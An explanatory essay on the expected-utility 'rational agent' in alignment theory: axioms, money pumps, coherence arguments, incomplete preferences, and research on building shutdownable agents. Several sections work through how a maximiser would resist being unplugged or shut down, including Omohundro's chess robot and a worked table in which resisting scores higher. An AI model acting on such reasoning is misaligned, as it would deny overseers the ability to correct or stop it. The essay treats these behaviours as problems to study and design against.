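# The Rational Agent in AI Alignment Theory and What It Assumes About Minds

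## What is the rational agent of alignment theory, and what is it used for?

In the theory of AI alignment, a rational agent is an idealised decision-maker that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how choices should fit beliefs and desires. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its standard form in 1944. Modern economics rests largely on it, and AI researchers adopted it too. Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that some of them include expected-utility maximisation in their definition of an ideal artificial agent.

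Alignment is the project of making powerful AI systems act according to human values. Gabriel divides it into a technical part (how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it should) and a normative part (which values or principles those should be). Both parts bear on the specification, the statement of how the system should behave. A specification may be a reward function, which scores the system's actions with numbers, a set of training labels, or a written document. Specifications are easy to get wrong. In one of Gabriel's examples, an agent that had learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept going in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

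Alignment theorists use the model of a rational agent to describe both AI systems and the people those systems serve. Critics from decision theory, cognitive science and feminist philosophy argue that this description relies on disputed views of the mind. Whether they are right depends on what the model contains.

### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or more worth choosing. A lottery is any option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability (a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome). A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

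The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a long walk and a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if it stays dry and the walker has nothing to carry.

Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

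Leave it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The theory recommends taking the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the theory would recommend leaving it. The choice therefore depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order.

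Those distances can't be observed directly. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring them with gambles. A person might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. We adjust *p* until the person is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, so we could instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4. For the same reason, one person's numbers can't be compared with another's. Two people may give identical answers about every gamble even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option.

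### The four axioms

Measurement of this sort works only if a person's preferences fit together in certain ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which ways. Write X ≽ Y for "the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y", X ≻ Y for strict preference, and *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The axioms, in the version that EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out, apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

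| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was. | If X ≻ Y and 0 < *p* < 1, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z |
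| Continuity | No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to be outweighed. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1, *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on the outcomes such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so *au* + *b* represents the same preferences as *u* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

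The theorem provides an as-if representation, which uses a utility function to describe an agent's behaviour but not what goes on inside the agent. *Math for AI Safety*, Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians, likewise describes preferences that behave "as if" they maximised something. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. There are separate arguments that such an agent would be open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off than it needed to be. EJT stresses that these arguments need further assumptions.

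People dispute the axioms themselves. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to compare any two options, such as making two more people literate and letting two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers reject this because they think rationality governs the judgements a person has and does not oblige anyone to have one. Most decision theorists ask only that it be possible to fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. Continuity implies that a rational person would accept a small enough chance of death for ten dollars, which sounds absurd, though people do accept such a chance when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

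Independence has the best-known counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais. A hundred numbered tickets go into a draw. In the first choice, option 1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on the rest, while option 2 pays $2,400 whatever happens. In the second choice everything is the same except that tickets 35–100 now pay nothing under either option. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and gamble on the $2,500 in the second. No utility function fits both answers. The first implies

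0.34 *u*($2,400) > 0.33 *u*($2,500) + 0.01 *u*($0)

and the second implies the same inequality turned round. One can rescue these people by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 differs from merely winning nothing. That move is available surprisingly often, and it has a cost that comes up below.

### Three uses in alignment theory

Philosophers use expected utility theory for several purposes. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes guiding one's own choices, judging whether a choice was rational, and interpreting or predicting what someone does. A theory may suit one of these purposes but not another. For example, people who are poor at estimating expected utilities may do better with a rule of thumb, even if expected utility is the right standard for judging their choices. Alignment theory has its own three uses for expected utility theory.

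The oldest use is predicting what advanced AI systems will do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's example, in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. Being unplugged would stop it winning games and so has very low utility. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore try to prevent it, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the website Arbital, opens with the question of why an advanced system would maximise expected utility. Levine gives two reasons. First, an agent with circular preferences pays to trade its way round the circle and ends up poorer, so competition may eliminate such agents. Second, reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions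 with a numerical reward, which gives training an explicit objective. He adds that trained agents often fail to adopt the reward as their own goal. EJT points to a shift from philosophers' claim that rational agents *ought* to satisfy the axioms to AI safety writers' conclusion that sufficiently advanced agents *will*. An argument about what rationality demands does not establish that forecast.

A second use is modelling the people whose values an AI system learns. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that a person's behaviour would maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same reasoning in recommender systems. Many designers aim to show users the item they are most likely to engage with, presuming this is the item they find most rewarding. Few researchers think that people choose perfectly. In the usual model,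 Boltzmann rationality, people choose better options more often, but not always. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, relies on a similar assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the wider view, which they call preferentism, that preferences can represent human values and that AI should be aligned with those preferences.

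The model also serves as an ideal for correcting people's values. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to order a dish, not knowing that it contains nuts, to which they are allergic. A sensible assistant would not simply carry out the request, even though it is clear. Gabriel discusses a proposal that would handle such cases by aligning AI with informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and informed. He observes that this puts "a corrective lens or filter" over observed preferences, and that it leaves harmful aims in place, because a well-informed and perfectly consistent person can still want to hurt somebody. Some philosophers take the idealisation further, to an observer who judges from no particular position.

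Evidence against one use of the rational agent may not count against the others. The choices people make in Allais's gambles are evidence against it as a model of how people choose. They are much weaker evidence against it as an ideal, since people can fall short of ideals, and they have little bearing on what a machine will do.

### When a false assumption is harmless

No person or machine fits the model exactly. Levine points out that a perfect maximiser would need unlimited computing power to update its beliefs and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. By itself, this is a weak objection to using the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists "omniscient and fully rational agents" alongside frictionless planes and point masses, and mechanics is still useful even though every real plane has friction.

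All of these are idealisations. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, describes an idealisation as a strategic falsehood, an assumption that scientists know to be false but adopt for a purpose, typically by setting some quantity to an extreme such as zero or infinity. To show when this does no harm, he uses Galileo's law of falling bodies, which ignores the air. The resulting error is negligible for many purposes when the body is a cannon ball, but not when it is a feather. Whether the same assumption is harmless therefore depends on what it is applied to and how much accuracy the job needs.

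The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a condition for applying conclusions about an ideal case to real ones: the closer a real system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to ideal behaviour. For example, the less friction a rink's ice has, the better the frictionless model predicts how a puck slides. Where the condition fails, a conclusion about the ideal case may hold only for that case. People who argue from rational agents to real systems often don't check whether the condition holds. Even if a perfect maximiser would resist being unplugged, that doesn't establish that a system which maximises only roughly, or only within some tasks, would resist roughly as much. Human behaviour departs from the model in partly systematic ways, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite loss aversion and the effects of how a question is framed. Errors that lean one way do not cancel out as random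 ones might, so for some purposes the model describes people poorly.

The comparison with physics fails when the ideal is used to correct people's preferences. An ideal of rationality is a standard, and a person's departures from it count as mistakes, whereas nobody thinks a table ought to have less friction. Mäki quotes the political philosopher Onora O'Neill's complaint that in idealisation "much (too much) that is false of human agents is added". He replies that an idealisation is not an assertion about the world, so its falsity is not an error. This is a good defence for a scientist who wants to isolate one cause among many. It is much less reassuring when an AI system acts on the corrected preferences, because anything false in the ideal may then become a reason to override someone.

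### Where does an assumption sit?

Critics of the rational agent usually object to something "the model assumes", which can mean any of three things. The assumption may be in the axioms. It may come from how someone interprets them, that is, from what they take "preference", "utility" or "outcome" to mean. Or it may come from how practitioners apply the model, through the data they collect, the outcomes they list and what they hold fixed.

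The four axioms do not require selfishness, though they are often charged with it. Someone can satisfy all four while preferring to give money to charity rather than spend it on lavish dinners, or preferring to die rather than let their child die. Selfishness can come in through interpretation. If utility means the agent's own pleasure, then every gift is made for the good feelings it brings the giver. Contemporary decision theorists mostly avoid this by treating utility as a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for. The economist Amartya Sen thought even that too simple, and suggested representing each person with separate rankings for narrow self-interest, for self-interest widened by sympathy, and for commitments that may go against both. Selfishness can also come in through application. John Stuart Mill stated openly in 1836 that political economy treats man "solely as a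 being who desires to possess wealth", and he declined to apply its conclusions where wealth is not the main object. A modeller who forgets that restriction is responsible for assuming selfishness.

Completeness is an axiom, so everyone who uses the theorem is committed to it, but how strong that commitment is depends on what they mean by a preference. If a preference is just a choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, completeness is a strong claim and quite possibly false.

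The same test applies to the objection by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that alignment with "human rewards" treats preferences as static, complete, acontextual and asocial. Of these assumptions, only completeness is in the axioms. The theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, wherever they came from and however long they last. An engineer adds the static and asocial assumptions by fitting a single fixed reward function to an individual's recorded choices. It is harder to say where the acontextual assumption comes from, since a modeller can include the context in the description of each outcome.

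Defenders of the model can abuse this test by retreating to the axioms whenever someone attacks an application. Thoma explains how little the axioms alone may rule out. Suppose an agent prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*, which breaks transitivity. If we redescribe the first *a* as "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and the second as "*a* when the alternative is *c*", they become different outcomes and the preferences no longer form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome proposes adding rules about which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about, but such rules go beyond the four axioms. *AI Impacts' What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, namely one that ranks that history highest. A model this flexible assumes and predicts almost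 nothing. Anyone who wants to use it to forecast a robot's behaviour or to correct a person's wishes has to commit to an interpretation, which critics are entitled to attack.

### Cognition, care and dependence

The dispute over cognition is about whether utilities and degrees of belief are real states of a mind or only a summary of its choices. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these the mentalistic and behaviouristic interpretations, and finds that philosophers mostly favour the first and economists the second. He argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how agents actually decide.

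Concern for another person may be one more preference, which a utility function could record with a number, or it may be a relationship that a number leaves out. Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from relationships, needs and dependence rather than impartial rules or total welfare. Gabriel mentions it in a footnote to his article, alongside the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person through other persons.

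Dependence raises the question of where preferences come from. Theorists of relational autonomy hold that social relationships help produce a person's capacity for self-government, or even partly constitute it, so values formed with others can still be a person's own. But relationships and circumstances can also limit what people want. Sen observed that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in comfort. An AI system that takes such adaptive preferences at face value will help keep people deprived.

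## Must a capable mind maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation?

AI systems won't necessarily satisfy the four axioms, so the forecast that advanced systems will maximise expected utility needs an argument. The usual one, called a coherence argument, is that capable agents will act as if maximising expected utility because otherwise they would choose options that are worse by their own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, traces this argument to Omohundro's 2007 paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro set out to derive expected utility "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

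One strategy dominates another if it is better in at least one respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. In EJT's reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. Unless some utility function represents an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

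Premise 1 is supposed to be a mathematical result, and premise 2 is a forecast. The conclusion is only that the AI can be described as if it maximised expected utility. Showing that it would also seek power or resist shutdown takes further argument.

### Pumping money out of circular preferences

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Give the customer a mushroom slice and a dollar, then make three offers:

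| Offer | Slice afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap mushroom for pineapple, for one cent | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Swap pineapple for onion, free | Onion | $0.99 |
| Swap onion for mushroom, free | Mushroom | $0.99 |

Each swap looks like an improvement, so the customer accepts them all and ends up with the original slice and a cent less. A hundred rounds would cost the customer the whole dollar. Keeping the mushroom slice dominates this strategy. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would stop the pump, so the pump doesn't show which topping the customer ought to like best.

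Yudkowsky extends the idea from rankings to quantities. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less. Someone who never wastes fruit this way acts as if each fruit had a steady price, and utility is just a common unit for such prices. A similar argument applies to probabilities. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails would value a bet that returns 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They would therefore trade a whole apple for a certain 0.8.

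The money pump for independence uses a version of Allais's gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky sets a switch to A and announces a coin toss. Heads gives nothing, while tails gives $1 million if the switch is at A or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, people with these preferences would pay a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin landed tails, they would pay another cent to move it back to A.

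These pumps work best on people who don't look ahead. Suppose the pizza customer knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. They know they would swap an onion slice for mushroom, which they like less than pineapple, so they refuse the onion and keep the pineapple. They have paid one cent for a topping they prefer to the original. Foresight also defeats the switch pump, because there is no point in paying to move the switch if you know you will pay to move it back. To exploit capable agents, a pump has to work even when they know every offer in advance, which requires extra premises.

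### What the theorems establish

Yudkowsky concedes that his demonstrations are not coherence theorems and refers readers to harder results that he thinks support the same conclusion. EJT examined the theorems that alignment writers cite and found that none establishes premise 1.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short of premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. | It has no bearing on dominated strategies. |
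| Savage | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. | The same. |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem of this type. | The same. |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee an agent a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them in the wrong way. | They constrain beliefs, not preferences. |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. | It constrains beliefs, not preferences. |
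| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. | It assumes complete and transitive preferences. |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, and Yudkowsky believes it is the real argument for expected utility. But the theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't show what happens to an agent without them. Omohundro overlooks the same axiom in his derivation. An agent may have no circular preferences and still have pairs of options it has never ranked.

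The most careful defence of the axioms is a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which gives a money-pump argument for each. As EJT points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If the argument for completeness fails, the other three no longer apply.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

If preferring an option just means choosing it, completeness may seem to need no defence. EJT replies that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways, and that we can distinguish them by slightly improving one of the options.

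If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one, however small, will make the agent prefer it. For example, an agent that doesn't mind which of two pots of ten one-dollar bills it gets will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, where an agent has no preference between two options and may still have none after one is slightly improved. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as stuck when the egg comes with a dollar.

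A gap in an agent's preferences can show up in a series of choices, though not in a single forced choice. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, counts an agent as having a preference when it always chooses one option over the other, and as lacking one when its choice varies at random. On Monday he picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. On Tuesday he picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, as he always would. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints, while mint with chocolate chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), call this pattern "strong incompleteness".

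### Chang's money pump

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows in advance which swaps it will be offered. At node 1, it can keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it reaches node 2, where it can keep B or swap it for A−.

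| Node 1 | Node 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | Not reached | A |
| Swap | Keep B | B |
| Swap | Swap | A− |

The agent can swap A for B at node 1 and B for A− at node 2 without going against its preferences at either node, because it doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. But if it makes both swaps, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−, so it would refuse the second swap.

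The pump doesn't force a loss, though. The agent's preferences also allow it to keep A at node 1 or B at node 2, and either choice avoids the loss. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each node would lose a quarter of the time. That risk is still a flaw in a supposedly capable agent, so anyone defending gaps in preferences has to explain how to eliminate it.

EJT does this with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent keeps A at node 1, it faces no further choice. If it swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so at node 2 the policy rules out A−, which it considers worse than A. It doesn't consider B worse than A, so it can keep B. The agent loses nothing by following the policy, since it never preferred A− to B.

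EJT proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. With foresight, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. Say B is worse than A, so the policy tells the agent to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so the agent would not have turned A down.

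The proof fails if the agent can't foresee its future options, and the agent may then find that everything left is worse than what it gave up. EJT attributes such a loss to ignorance rather than to gaps in the agent's preferences. That's fair as a point about rationality, but real systems often don't know what offers are coming. The policy also requires memory, and a commenter on the essay asked whether an agent might have better uses for that memory.

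Gustafsson argues against this escape. He holds that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. On this principle, choosing A− at node 2 can't be irrational, since A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. But swapping twice is irrational as a whole, so one of the swaps must be irrational, which leaves the swap at node 1. From this he derives a general requirement to keep A in such cases, which he uses to build a pump that does force a loss.

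Many people find it plausible that past choices should not affect present ones, but a forecast about AI can rely on this principle only if advanced agents will in fact choose that way. Any agent that follows EJT's policy is a counterexample. Thornley makes the same point about resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Engineers only need resolute choice to be possible, even though philosophers may call it irrational.

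### Do gaps cost the agent anything?

Some readers objected that EJT's title is false because the theorems exist and bear on coherence. One theorem about cycles of swaps is easy to prove. If an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and never pays overall for a series of swaps that ends where it began, then an agent that would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. This could be called a coherence theorem. But it assumes that the agent can price every swap, which already rules out gaps in its preferences, and it yields no utility function for an agent that has them. The objection to premise 1 therefore doesn't depend on whether such results count as coherence theorems, although the truth of the title does.

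Wentworth and Lorell give a more substantial reply. They treat an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto, so it trades only when no member loses. Suppose the committee holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+, a slightly better version of A. One member values A, B and A+ at 1, 0 and 2, and another values them at 1, 3 and 2. The first member would lose by the first swap and the second member by the second, so the committee keeps A, although both members prefer A+. Both would gain by agreeing in advance to make the two swaps, and the committee would then act as if it ranked A+ above B and B above A. On this view, agents with gaps will tend to make such agreements and so complete their preferences.

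The loss comes from vetoing trades one at a time, and EJT objects that an agent with gaps need not choose that way. His own policy doesn't obviously help here, since an agent that keeps A at the start hasn't yet turned anything down. A rule that compares whole plans does help. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes one called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable to it at the time. Petersen wants the agent to be opportunistic, which means that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This is stronger than unexploitability, which means only that nobody can force the agent into a sure loss. In the committee's case, a planner would reject keeping A, because the plan that leads to A+ is better. It could still choose either B or A+, so the gap between them remains.

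So gaps in an agent's preferences need not leave it worse off, but they may not last. Charlie Steiner observed in a comment on EJT's essay that an agent which sticks to its past choices will look from outside as if it had complete preferences. Once it has swapped A for B and refused A−, an observer would conclude that it ranks B above A−. After enough choices, the observer may see few gaps left. EJT answers that a coherence argument can't treat the agent as a black box. Since any behaviour fits some utility function, we can predict what an agent will do next only if we say what its preferences are about, and then we can check for gaps.

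Critics also point out that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, one can usually construct an equally capable agent without them that is often simpler. Training might then favour complete preferences even if gaps did no harm. This is possible, but money pump arguments can't establish it, because it is a claim about what training tends to produce.

### How much is it worth to be unexploitable?

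The philosopher Adam Bales, who commented on a draft of EJT's essay, suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. He still rejects the coherence argument, partly because he finds no true money pump for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that dreads some outcome so much that it would pay a cent to remove a risk of it, whether that risk is 10% or 0.001%. This may be odd, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it isn't trapped into a sure loss.

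Bales also doubts premise 2. A weakness does harm only if someone exploits it, and to run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Anyone who meets these conditions could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which work on perfectly coherent agents too. Coherence is also hard to achieve, because computing the best choice over a detailed picture of the world is intractable, and developers could put the same effort into making a system better at something else.

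Company boards show that a group can survive competition with some incoherence in its preferences. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but the majority still prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms still let boards vote, presumably because the benefits outweigh the risk that someone will exploit this cycle.

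Despite these objections, developers and competitors will tend to remove incoherence that causes large losses and is easy to exploit, so advanced systems may come close to maximising expected utility in the situations they meet most often. This gives some reason to expect few blatantly circular preferences, but much less reason to expect an AI to have a preference between every two options, since an agent that lacks some of these preferences can still avoid exploitation by planning.

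### Building gaps in on purpose

One of Thornley's critics asked for a concrete and sensible example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley tries to design one in his work on the shutdown problem, which is the problem of building an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise does its job well.

Complete preferences make it hard to design an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. Thornley describes a trajectory as a possible life of the agent, ending at shutdown. An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between a short trajectory and a long one only if it values them exactly equally. It may then resist shutdown if the long one improves slightly, or seek shutdown if the short one does. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two, it still prefers neither after a slight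 improvement to one. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. An agent that satisfies POST might still want as many paperclips as possible, but it would have no preference about how long it runs.

Real choices involve uncertainty about when shutdown will come. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to choose X over Y whenever

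Σ *u*(X | *l*) > Σ *u*(Y | *l*),

where *u*(X | *l*) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length *l*, and the sums run over all the possible lengths. This is expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths taken out. To see the effect, suppose an agent will achieve 10 units of utility if shutdown comes early and 100 if it comes late, and that the two are equally likely. Resisting would cost 1 unit in either case but raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%.

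| | Leave the button alone | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 |
| Thornley's rule | 10 + 100 = 110 | 9 + 99 = 108 |

An expected utility maximiser resists shutdown, while Thornley's agent won't give up even 1 unit to do so. The agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Thornley adds that its preferences will be complete in deployment, presumably because nearly all real options leave some chance of shutdown at every moment. So even the gaps in this agent's preferences wouldn't make it visibly indecisive.

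Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train such agents. Their agents collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays a grid repeatedly, and its reward in round *i* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *c* is the value of the coin it collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant λ was 0.9. With two lengths, repeating the first round's choice in round 2 multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

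Cullen and colleagues scored neutrality by how random the choice of length was, and usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. On 200 grids not used in training, agents trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms scored about 0.75 on both measures. Agents trained with one algorithm were 11% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, and those trained with the other were 18% more useful, possibly because choosing at random reduced overfitting. A large language model, which chose from five written options instead of moving through a grid, scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. These results show that training can make agents both neutral and useful, and that this carries over to new puzzles, but not that it would hold in a system that understands what shutdown is and has much to gain by avoiding it.

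The measure of usefulness also leaves out what an agent loses by being neutral about how long it lives. In one grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short life, or press the button and collect one worth 4 in a longer life. A perfectly neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always presses and gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that this loss has no upper limit, and that longer lives are often better because the agent can do more good in them. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer life, and might resist shutdown to get it. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown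 when it matters, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for expecting such resistance are incomplete.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) take another approach in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The incomplete preferences in their title are those of the person the AI assists, and the AI has to allow for them when it learns what that person wants. For the shutdown problem, they give up a different part of the standard model. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 units and finishing the task is worth 1,001, an agent that adds up utilities will finish the task. Raising the value of obedience only helps until a more valuable task comes along. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

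This ordering has no gaps, but it violates continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no money pump. An agent that applied it strictly under uncertainty would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely.

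## Does a utility function describe how a mind works?

Even if the coherence argument worked, and every advanced AI system acted as if it maximised expected utility, we would still know very little about how such a system thinks, or even what it would do. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this with a robot that only twitches.

### A utility function for twitching

The robot has a program that picks its next twitch, given everything that has happened so far. To write down a utility function for it, let the outcomes be complete histories of the world, and define

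*u*(*h*) = 1 if every movement the robot makes in history *h* is the one its program picks, and 0 otherwise.

Running the program leads to a history with a utility of 1, whatever the rest of the world does. No history can score higher, so the robot maximises expected utility. The same method works for any other program. If we give every history the same utility, even a robot that twitches at random maximises expected utility, because no behaviour is better than any other.

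The robot can't be money-pumped either. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer by selling them a flight to Paris and then a flight home. The customer isn't worried, because they wanted to visit Paris and come back. An agent that cares about whole histories can always give this sort of answer.

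Shah concludes that a system can maximise expected utility without being goal-directed. Roughly, a goal-directed system steers towards some result in many different situations and gathers resources that help. The twitching robot maximises a utility function but is harmless, so the fact that an AI system maximises some utility function can't by itself show that the system is dangerous.

The model rules out more behaviour if we limit what utilities can depend on. If only the final state of the world counts, someone who flies to Paris and back and ends up exactly as they were, but with less money, has wasted the money. This limit isn't enough, because we could still give the highest utility to whatever final state a robot happens to reach. We also have to require one utility function to fit the robot's behaviour from many starting points. If the robot goes to its charger from every corner of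 the room, a function that ranks being at the charger highest fits every run and predicts the next one. If it ends up by the door on one run and by the window on another, though it could have reached either place both times, a function fits only if it ranks the two places equally.

With these limits, a utility function can summarise much of an agent's behaviour. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, and if an agent obeys the axioms, ten numbers determine its choices among all of them. The twitching robot's utility function summarises nothing, because we need the robot's whole program to write the function down. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function, but argues that when it is a good idea to model something this way, its behaviour will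 at least seem goal-directed to the modeller.

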